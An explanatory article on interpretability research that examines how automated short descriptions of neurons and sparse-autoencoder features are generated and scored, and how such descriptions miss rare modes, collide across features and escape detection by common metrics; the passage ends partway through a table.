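# What is lost when a model component is summarized by a single description

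## How does a model component get a one-line description?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers usually divide a network into small components and try to work out what each one does. Large models have too many components for anyone to study them all by hand, so researchers now commonly give each one a short description, often under twenty words, meant to explain what it responds to or does. A typical description would be "possessive pronouns that refer to a group."

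For many purposes, researchers then use the description in place of the component. A researcher looking for the part of a model that deals with flattery, for example, will search the descriptions and examine only the components whose descriptions match. That search will miss anything a component does that its description omits. How much the descriptions omit depends first of all on how they are produced.

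At first researchers wrote these descriptions by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the modern practice to the mid-2010s. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized the filters of an image-recognition network and saw edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in the deeper ones. Soon afterwards Karpathy and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues, examined individual neurons in text-processing networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line. Inspecting neurons by hand is feasible for a few dozen but not for hundreds of thousands.

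### Neurons, attention heads and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer of the model updates. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have two kinds of layers.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and the head brings in a mixture of the information at those positions in proportion to them. One head may put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another may put it on the last mention of the same name.

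The other layers, called multilayer perceptrons, work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by its learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A component's activation is the number it outputs at one position in a text, and the component fires when that number is far from zero. (A head outputs a vector, so researchers who want a single activation for it must first reduce the vector to one number.) Descriptions rely on the fact that a component carries information about how passages differ if it fires on some and stays near zero on others. If a component fires only on passages that mention dogs, "dogs" is a decent description.

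### Why one neuron may fire on unrelated things

Many neurons do not fit this scheme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron, in a small language model its authors trained, that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Here, a mode is a group of inputs on which a component plays the same role. A component with several unrelated modes is polysemantic, and one with a single meaning is monosemantic.

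The usual explanation for why one neuron fires for many unrelated reasons is superposition. Text contains far more distinguishable things (languages, topics, citation styles, grammatical roles) than a layer has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a trained network represents each of these things by its own direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of many neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Overlapping directions interfere when they are active together, but this seldom happens because most of the things are rare. For example, few passages are both Korean and an HTTP request. Each neuron takes part in many directions, so it fires for many unrelated things.

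Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has several meanings, though. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a small calculation, in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that fires on both.

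Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing after the fact. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. It rewrites each vector x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) measures how much of that direction is present. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the f values, so that for any given token all but a few of them are zero. One unit of this dictionary is a feature, and its f(x) is its activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors from a single layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries that ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They present the features as more monosemantic than neurons, which is a weaker claim than saying that each has one meaning.

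Features pose the same labeling problem as neurons, but on a larger scale. Training produces each feature as a numbered direction with no name, and there may be millions of them.

### From a corpus to a phrase

The standard way to produce descriptions in bulk comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university class, calls the model under study the subject model and the language model that writes the descriptions the explainer. The procedure has four steps, and its best-documented open version is in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

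Researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record every activation. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text, split into sequences of 256 tokens. Even in a sample that large, some features rarely or never fire. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never fired.

Next, for each component, they select some of the passages on which it fired. The simplest way is to take the passages with the highest activation, called the top-activating examples.

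These passages then go to the explainer in a prompt that marks where the component fired and how strongly. According to EleutherAI, the research group behind the open version, Bills and colleagues put one token on each line, followed by a tab and its activation. Paulo and colleagues instead show each passage as running text, with the active tokens emphasized and their strengths given afterwards. Their explainer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each. For one feature, the passages included "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and a sentence about the term "regression". The resulting description was that the feature fires on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

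Finally, a language model tests the description on other passages and gives it a score.

Bills and colleagues ran their version of the method on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8. The researchers kept the descriptions short deliberately, but OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the method because a neuron's behavior may be too complex to describe briefly, for instance if the neuron represents many distinct concepts.

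Current pipelines follow the same basic steps, but they mostly describe SAE features instead of neurons, and they cost far less. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features would cost about $1,300 with its pipeline and a Llama explainer, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. The change that most affects what a description contains is how examples are chosen. Many researchers now divide a component's activations into quantiles, which are bands from weakest to strongest with equal numbers of cases in each, and draw some examples from every band instead of using only the strongest activations.

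Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the top-activating examples tend to be concise and specific, and fit those examples well, but fail to capture the rest of the distribution. Descriptions written from examples across the whole activation range cover more varied cases but sometimes fit the strongest ones less well, and sampling evenly from every tenth of the range can produce descriptions too broad to be informative. One phrase has to fit every example in the sample, so it gets vaguer as the sample gets more varied.

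In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues use the newer method to build a detector of AI-written text whose verdicts a person could check. For each feature, they sort documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each document, and add a band of documents on which it never fires. The explainer is given a snippet from each of ten documents, with angle brackets around every token whose activation exceeds a tenth of the feature's maximum. The detector then uses only features whose descriptions pass a minimum score.

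### The simulation score and the detection score

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Both use a language model in place of a human reader and measure how well it can predict the component's behavior from the description alone.

The simulation score comes from Bills and colleagues. A language model receives the description and a passage, and guesses the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guessed activations s and the real ones a, that is, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

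r = cov(a, s) / (σₐ · σₛ).

The score is 1 when the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The test set usually mixes top-activating passages with random ones.

The detection score requires less of the judge model. The judge receives the description and a set of whole passages, and has to identify which passages activate the component without pointing to a token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes the score as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Other researchers report the share of activating passages that the judge catches (sensitivity) and the share of non-activating passages that it correctly rejects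 (specificity), or combine precision and sensitivity into an F1 score.

Paulo and colleagues favor yes-or-no tests of this kind because a typical SAE feature is at zero on more than 99.99% of passages, so most of what there is to predict is whether it fires at all. Detection also takes little enough compute to include passages from a wide range of activation strengths, although van der Ben and colleagues tested only the top-activating passages against random ones. Their main finding is that either score can change considerably with the choice of corpus or the random draw of examples.

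Papers also differ somewhat in how they use these names. The "simulation score" that Dugan and colleagues report differs from both definitions above. A model guesses which band each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bands.

### What researchers ask the explainer for

An explainer given ten or forty passages could report more than one pattern, but prompts published in 2026 show that researchers often instruct it to report only one.

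*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that reads several layers of a model at once, and its appendix includes the full prompt used to describe their features. GPT-4o receives ten tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and fifteen on which it does not fire, each with five tokens of context on either side. It must describe "the main pattern" in the activations "in as concise a way as possible", in fewer than 20 words. It must not "make lists of possible explanations or activations", and it need not mention uninformative examples. GPT-4o writes descriptions such as "The comma following 'One day' in a narrative opening."

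The prompt's stated reason for a single pattern is that the component fires on only a small fraction of tokens. This is a weak argument, because a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand can still respond to two unrelated patterns. The test that follows is also unlikely to reveal a second pattern that appears only at lower activations, because the judge receives the top-activating examples mixed with random ones, and such a pattern will hardly ever come up among them. The descriptions reached a mean sensitivity and specificity of 88% or higher on this test.

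*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that handles both images and text, and uses an even shorter prompt. The explainer sees at most five top-activating samples and must write "one short, lower-case sentence" that completes the words "this neuron activates for". The sentence should rely on consistent patterns, be specific, and use "no hedging". One of the resulting descriptions, "beside or next to relations between objects", has an F1 of 0.8. The instruction against hedging discourages qualifications such as "mostly" or "and occasionally", which could record a second kind of input that activates the neuron.

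Dugan and colleagues request more in their prompt. For each feature, they want a terse description of 20 words or less, up to three keywords, and a longer description in three sentences. The last of these sentences should name the words or phrases that activate the feature more weakly, in the lower bands. But the scoring model receives only the terse description, and its score determines whether a feature enters the detector. Users of the finished tool see the longer description when they hover over a highlighted word.

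There are practical reasons to ask for a single short description. Short phrases are easy to search and compare, and a language model allowed to list every possibility often will. But when researchers ask an explainer for a single pattern and it returns one, that is not evidence that the component has only one.

### One embedding per component

Some methods summarize a component with an embedding instead of text. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from an image or a text, and inputs with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

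Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, apply this to networks that process images. For each neuron they collect the images that activate it most and crop away the parts that contribute almost nothing to the activation. They pass the crops through a model such as CLIP, which places images and texts in one shared space, and average the results. With E as the set of crops and F as the embedding model, the neuron's summary is

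ϑ = (1/|E|) · Σ F(x), summed over all x in E.

In their experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, about 30 examples were enough for the average to settle.

Every component is then a vector in a space that a computer can search. To find neurons for a concept, a user embeds a word or picture and looks for the neurons whose vectors point in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity. To label the neurons, Dreyer and colleagues embed a fixed list of concepts and give each neuron the closest one, or no label if nothing on the list is close enough.

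Taking the average has much the same effect as asking for "the main pattern" in a prompt. Dreyer and colleagues say it smooths out noisy background signals, which is fair when the examples share one meaning and differ only in incidental ways. But if 27 of a neuron's 30 images show dogs and three show cars, the cars make up only a tenth of the average, and the nearest label will almost certainly be about dogs. With fifteen of each, the average falls between the two groups and may not be very close to either. The 30 separate embeddings would show the split, but search and labeling use only the average. Dreyer and colleagues do offer a separate measure of polysemanticity.

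## What information does a single description leave out?

A component turns the text so far into a number, its activation, and changes the model's internal state by an amount that depends on that number. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing neurons, writes the activation as a function a(x) of the text x, and treats the texts on which a neuron fires strongly as a mixture of K groups, one for each concept that activates it. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the internal state, and later layers respond to the result. A complete description of a component would give its activation on every text and its effect on everything that follows.

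A description is a lossy code for a component's behavior. Like a compressed photograph, it keeps enough to reconstruct the original approximately. Information theorists study how many bits (the rate) such a code needs to keep the error (the distortion) below a given level. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to SAEs, with the number of active features as the rate and the reconstruction error as the distortion. For descriptions, the natural counterparts are the length of the text and the error a reader makes when predicting the component's behavior from it.

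A description of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 carries at most about 270 bits. If a feature fires on one token in ten thousand, listing where it fires in a corpus of ten million tokens takes about 15,000 bits, assuming the positions follow no pattern. A short description can still work well because the positions usually do follow a pattern, and the reader already knows it. Someone who reads "plural nouns" can find the plural nouns in a text without further help. But each departure from the familiar concept takes extra words to describe, so a short description has room for only a few.

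There are at least six kinds of information that it can omit:

- Further modes: Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, which the description "Colorado" would miss.
- Conditions of context: in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a feature with the description "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026).
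- Weak activations: another feature in that model, supposedly for mentions of climate change, is active on 96.67% of all tokens, so its description can account for only a tiny part of its activity.
- The opposite pole: in many current models a neuron can output negative numbers, in which case it subtracts its vector instead of adding it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that plays its role only through negative activations, so a description of its highest activations would miss that role.
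- The effect on the output: according to Shone and Dunlap, the same neuron promotes the word "John" both when the text asks for the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, but its automated description leaves the name out.
- What separates the component from similar ones: three features in Llama 3.1 8B have exactly the same description, "references to coffee", but they fire differently on the same text and have different effects when researchers steer them.

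Some of these omissions come from a bad description, and a better one of the same length would fix them. For example, one of the three coffee features also fires on "coffin". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* attributes both responses to the token "coff". When the researchers steered the feature strongly downward and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". A description that named the letters "coff" would cover both cases. The "John" neuron is harder to classify because it has two unrelated kinds of input and one output. It has two roles if researchers classify it by its inputs, but only one if they classify it by its output.

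SAE features can also have modes that no single phrase covers. Mencattini and colleagues show, under simplified assumptions, that if an SAE can use only a few features at a time, merging concepts that often occur together can improve its reconstruction, and training then favors the merged feature.

### What averaging does to a second mode

When researchers summarize a component by one embedding, the loss of a second mode is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that every example from a neuron's first mode has the embedding u, and every example from its second mode has the embedding v. Both vectors have length 1 and they are orthogonal (at right angles), so their cosine similarity is 0. If a share p of the examples belongs to the first mode, the average is

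m = p·u + (1 − p)·v,

and its cosine similarities with the two modes are

cos(m, u) = p / √(p² + (1 − p)²),  cos(m, v) = (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Share of examples in each mode | Similarity with the first mode | Similarity with the second mode |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.999 | 0.05 |

With an even split, the average names neither mode and may name another concept instead. A concept that has a similarity of only 0.6 with each mode has a similarity of 0.85 with their average, so it would rank above both modes in a search for the nearest concept, even though none of the neuron's examples show it. The average may also match no listed concept well. This is consistent with Dreyer and colleagues' observation that polysemantic neurons in VGG-16, an image-recognition network, generally matched the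 lists of concepts less well.

An uneven split is worse in one respect, because the summary looks more reliable as the second mode gets rarer. With a 95-to-5 split, the average matches the common mode almost perfectly, but its similarity to the rare mode is so low that a search for the rare mode's concept would rank the neuron among many unrelated ones.

Real embeddings are messier, because examples of one mode differ from each other and different modes are rarely exactly orthogonal. The choice of examples can also exclude a rare mode before any averaging. If 5% of a neuron's strong activations belong to that mode, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none of them. If the mode also tends to produce weaker activations, the 30 strongest may not include it at all.

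The average still contains the rare mode, as a small component in the direction of v, though it may not be recoverable. Earlier work on word embeddings examined a similar case. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean an article of clothing or a drawn match. They proved, under a simplified statistical model of how text arises, that the embedding of such a word is approximately the average of the embeddings its senses would have had separately, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses and trained embeddings for them. With ten such pairs, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted averages.

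Arora and colleagues could also partly reverse the averaging. Their method finds about 2,000 directions that many words share and expresses each word as a combination of at most five of them. For "tie" it recovered directions for clothing, sports results and electrical cables, plus a mistaken one for opera singers. When the method had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about the same as non-native English speakers. But when they allowed more than five directions per word, the additional ones often had coefficients too small to distinguish from noise. A mode that makes up 5% of an average would probably also be hard to distinguish from noise.

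It is easier not to average in the first place. Dreyer and colleagues' polysemanticity measure divides a neuron's example embeddings into two clusters, sums the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. In the orthogonal case above, the result is 1 at any ratio if the sample includes both modes and the clustering separates them. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) keeps the clusters themselves as the summary. For each neuron in GPT-2 small, it takes the first 100 examples that reach at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, instead of the 100 strongest, to catch behavior below the maximum.

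### One description for many components

A description can be correct about everything a component does and still not identify it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, because several features share one description. Collision would therefore remain a problem even if Cammarata is right, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons are understandable as they are.

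To measure it, McCann defines descriptive resolution, the amount of information that a description gives about a feature's identity. Let F be a feature chosen at random from N features, with equal chances, and let A be its description. Then

I(F;A) = H(F) − H(F|A).

H(F) is the uncertainty about which feature is being described before reading the description, which is log₂ N bits for N features. H(F|A) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. If n features share a description, a reader who knows the description still needs log₂ n bits to identify the right one, and H(F|A) is the average of this quantity over all features. With four features, for example, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If two of them share a description and the other two each have their own, 1 bit remains for each of the features that share and none for the others, so H(F|A) is 0.5 bits and the resolution is 1.5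 bits. The resolution would be the full 2 bits if every feature had its own description, and zero if all four shared one.

A set of k different descriptions can therefore provide at most log₂ k bits. A thousand phrases give at most about 10 bits, while identifying one feature among a million takes about 20. Larger dictionaries also tend to contain finer distinctions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites an example from Anthropic's research: a single "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with 1 million features became two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. The label "San Francisco" would be accurate for all eleven but would not distinguish between them.

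McCann measured how precisely experts' handwritten labels identify 722 features in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels come from the Sparse Feature Circuits project of Marks and colleagues. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. Even if the experts had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels could have provided only 7.88 bits.

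The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features from 18 different sites in the two models, where a site is one part of one layer, such as its attention output. These features differ, according to notes the experts attached to some of them. Some fire in algebra or scientific writing, some fire in several languages, and some promote particular words such as "are" and "were". Across the whole collection, 70 features have a note, and 39 of those notes qualify the label with words like "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". This is good evidence that the experts knew their labels were incomplete. It does not show how often labels are incomplete in general, since people are more likely to write a note when there is something to qualify.

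A label shared by several features becomes a problem when someone uses it in place of the feature. A researcher looking at one feature in a known layer does not need a unique label, because the feature already has a number that identifies it. But a researcher may also report, for example, that a model uses its plural-noun feature to choose a verb. McCann points out that this means the model uses one of the features with that label, and here there are 101 of them.

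A shared label may also be correct. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a good dictionary needs one concept per feature and one feature per concept. They call a dictionary redundant when it contains distinct features whose directions are nearly identical. Two such features probably should have the same description, and the fault is then in the SAE. McCann acknowledges that some collisions are harmless in this way, but his figures do not separate them from the others. However, Dreyer and colleagues, who found over a hundred dog-related neurons in one image network, caution that components with similar meanings may have different functions. For example, the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish look alike, but a model that has to distinguish the two animals may use them very differently.

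### A score for telling components apart

A detection score cannot reveal collision, because it never compares one feature with another. McCann proposes an additional test, the discrimination score, which measures whether the description favors its own feature over similar ones. It has four steps:

1. Record which texts each feature fires on, and find the k features whose texts overlap most with those of the feature under test. The overlap is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
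2. For each of these neighbors, draw m pairs of texts. In every pair, the feature under test fires on one text and the neighbor does not, while on the other text it is the reverse.
3. Give a judge model the description of the feature under test, and have it estimate for each text how likely the feature is to fire.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the right text, and average this over the neighbors.

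Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbor fires on plural nouns in biology. The description "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either text, so the score is about 0.5, the same as guessing. The description "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

With eight neighbors and four pairs each, McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. As a correction that takes less compute, he suggests dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the description. This seems too crude to be much use, because it penalizes harmless duplicates as severely as real confusions, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding an irrelevant word that makes the description unique. The discrimination score does not have these weaknesses. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, there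 are no pairs to draw, so neither feature lowers the other's score. But McCann has not run the test on any features, and its results will depend on how researchers choose the neighbors.

### Do machine-written descriptions collide as often?

The 82.1% figure comes from one unusual collection. The fifteen most common labels all concern nouns, verbs and pronouns, and McCann says resolution is lower in Gemma (62% of the maximum, against 81% in Pythia) mainly because more of its labeled features belong to the same conceptual region. A random sample of features would probably cover a wider range of subjects and share fewer labels. But McCann counts only exact matches, so collisions look rarer than they are because "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels.

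He did not test machine-written descriptions. He expects them to collide at least as often, because explainer models are given fewer examples than the experts were and have tighter budgets. That is plausible, but the expert labels average three words, while explainers often write ten or twenty. Longer descriptions will rarely match word for word, so a fair comparison has to be based on their meaning.

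He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, made a comparison of this kind with 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were least similar, and checked how many of them had descriptions among the most similar 10% of all pairs. For the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, the share was 15.92%. For descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, it was 6.66%, and for those from their own explainer, which they trained to write descriptions that lead to activating texts, it was 3.74%. If the similarity of descriptions had nothing to do with the similarity of features, the share would be 10%, so the default descriptions did worse than chance. (The least similar directions may include opposites, though, and opposites can have related meanings.)

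The size of the improvement suggests that much of the collision comes from vague descriptions. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The explainer that He and colleagues trained identifies the first with HTML and CSS elements and the second with code that sets up databases, especially in the Laravel framework. In a similar example from *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a feature that consistently fires most strongly on the word "forever" has the Neuronpedia description "lasting, enduring, eternal states", which would fit a feature for "eternal" equally well.

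A more detailed description does not always distinguish a feature from similar ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found over 150 features across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B whose machine-written descriptions mention coffee. Five of them are in layer 18, with different descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each of the five, the researchers hand-picked ten terms that should fit it better than the other four, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the café feature, and measured how strongly all five responded. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own terms than the other features did. This is a small test with hand-picked terms, but it is similar to discrimination scoring. Someone who wanted to steer the model toward cafés could not rely on these descriptions to choose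 the right feature, and would have to try all five.

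## Why can a description score well and still miss a rare function?

Imagine a component that fires on one passage in ten thousand. Of the passages it fires on, 99% record the moves of a chess game and 1% are knitting patterns for socks. An explainer describes the component as "chess notation". Suppose that the component fires on every passage with chess notation, and that the judge model makes no mistakes.

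The judge then catches 99% of the activating passages, so the description's sensitivity, which papers on scoring usually call recall, is 0.99. There are no false alarms, so its specificity is 1. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 0.995. A description that also covered the sock patterns would score 1.

A difference of 0.005 is too small to detect in practice. Paulo and colleagues score each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. If the judge is right nine times out of ten, a score from these 200 passages has a standard error of about 0.02, four times the difference.

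### How many passages would reveal the second mode?

A researcher who draws 50 activating passages at random has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting no sock patterns, in which case the description gets a perfect score. The researcher needs about 300 passages for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Even then, a single sock pattern among 300 passages looks like an outlier. Three might start to look systematic, but a 95% chance of getting at least three requires about 630 passages.

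Many features rarely fire in the corpus used to study them. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, an average of 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features per layer fired no more than 200 times. This share fell to 15% with text closer to the model's training data.

The explainer is just as unlikely to be shown the rare mode. With 40 activating passages drawn at random, there is a 67% chance that none is a sock pattern. Even if one is included, the description may still omit it, because Paulo and colleagues' prompt, like the one for crosscoder features, forbids listing possible interpretations.

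These figures assume that the passages are drawn at random. If the component fires more weakly on socks than on chess, the 40 or even 400 passages that activate it most strongly will all be about chess. A researcher who uses top-activating examples both to write and to score the description will never see a sock pattern.

Sampling from every band of activation strength removes this obstacle, but it is hardly more likely to find the rare mode than a random draw of the same size. Suppose that all the sock patterns fall in the weakest tenth of the activations, where they make up a tenth of the passages. A test with ten passages from each of the ten bands misses them with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A random draw of 100 passages misses them 37% of the time. To do much better, a researcher would have to take extra passages from the weak band, and would need a reason to look there.

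Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from top-activating examples with ones written from the whole range of activations. They tested both kinds for more than 500 features, on ten passages from each tenth of the range. The descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages, but they caught fewer of the activating ones, and the share they caught fell faster toward the weak end of the range.

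One of the features studied by Paulo and colleagues resembles the chess component. Given the strongest examples, the explainer described it as a buffer that separates or protects things. Given examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television show. The first description had a detection accuracy of 0.74 and the second 0.93. On fuzzing, a related test in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones, the accuracies were 0.80 and 0.95. They point out that a test using only the strongest examples would not have shown this difference.

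But a wider sample does not always help. For another feature, the description based on the top examples was about food, often leftovers, and had an accuracy of 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The description based on the whole range was vague, about tokens near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, hardly better than guessing.

### What happens when the test goes beyond the usual sample?

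Bills and colleagues scored the first large set of machine-written descriptions, which covered GPT-2 neurons, on far fewer passages. Each neuron's simulation score came from ten passages, five top-activating and five random, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to explain why this sample misses errors. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. The error can affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%. A function missing from the description is even harder to detect. The chess component fires on a sock pattern in one passage in a million, so the chance that five random passages include one of these is about five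 in a million.

To find out how good the descriptions were, Huang and colleagues took a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. They interpreted each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything it covers and on nothing else, and tested the two halves of the claim separately:

- For false positives, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired.
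- For false negatives, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the description covered them.

The descriptions were among the best-scoring 0.6% of all the descriptions, but they covered only 50% of the cases on which the neurons fired (the recall). The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that the descriptions covered (the precision), and the mean F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron with the description "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta", but it did fire in a sentence about someone who opened a bakery.

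The exact numbers have two limitations. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as a firing, so some of the misses may be weak activations that mean little. They also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score, but every neuron in the sample had a score of 0.8 or more, and a correlation within such a narrow range is weak evidence about the rest of the scale. It does suggest that a researcher who has already selected the top scorers cannot use the score to pick the most accurate among them.

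Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the output. They chose tasks that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and ran the prompt with some neurons set to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did, though they did better on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did much better on every task. The descriptions may not be the only cause of the weak results, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

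Vague wording also makes omissions harder to detect. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One description, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves open whether the neuron should fire on 1995. If a judge model interprets such phrases broadly, a description can get credit for cases that its author never saw.

### Which errors change the score?

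Even with a perfect judge and unlimited text, a description's score depends on the metric. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collected 18 metrics from earlier studies and standard statistics, and tested whether each one detects two kinds of error. Both tests started from the correct labels for a concept, which mark the inputs where it is present. The missing-labels test removed a random half of these labels, making the concept too narrow, and the extra-labels test added false labels until the total doubled, making it too broad. A metric passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every version of that test.

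Only five metrics passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (among inputs where the concept is present or the component fires, the share where both are true). Recall failed the extra-labels test completely, because broadening a description never reduces the number of activating inputs it covers. Balanced accuracy also failed that test, as did the area under the ROC curve, which van der Ben and colleagues use as their detection score.

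The main reason is how rarely the component fires. When a neuron fires on more than 10% of inputs, wrongly labeling extra inputs as activating changes every metric except recall. When it fires very rarely, as most SAE features do, even a description that covers twice as many inputs as it should produces false positives on only a tiny share of the non-activating inputs, so specificity hardly changes.

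A good metric can also fail because of how the inputs are chosen. Correlation passed both tests when Oikarinen and colleagues drew inputs at random. When they used 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, similar to the mix that Bills and colleagues used, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat polysemanticity as a problem of missing labels, because a description of one mode is too narrow for a component with two. But their test removes half of the labels, while a rare mode may account for only 1% of them. The table shows the scores an error-free judge would give three descriptions of the chess component on unlimited text. For the third description, "chess notation or knitting patterns", we assume that every million passages include a hundred knitting patterns and that the component fires on only one of them, the one for socks.

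| Metric | Half of the chess passages' share of firings and nothing else (50% of firings) | "Chess notation" (99% of firings) | "Chess notation or knitting patterns" (all firings, about as many false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |
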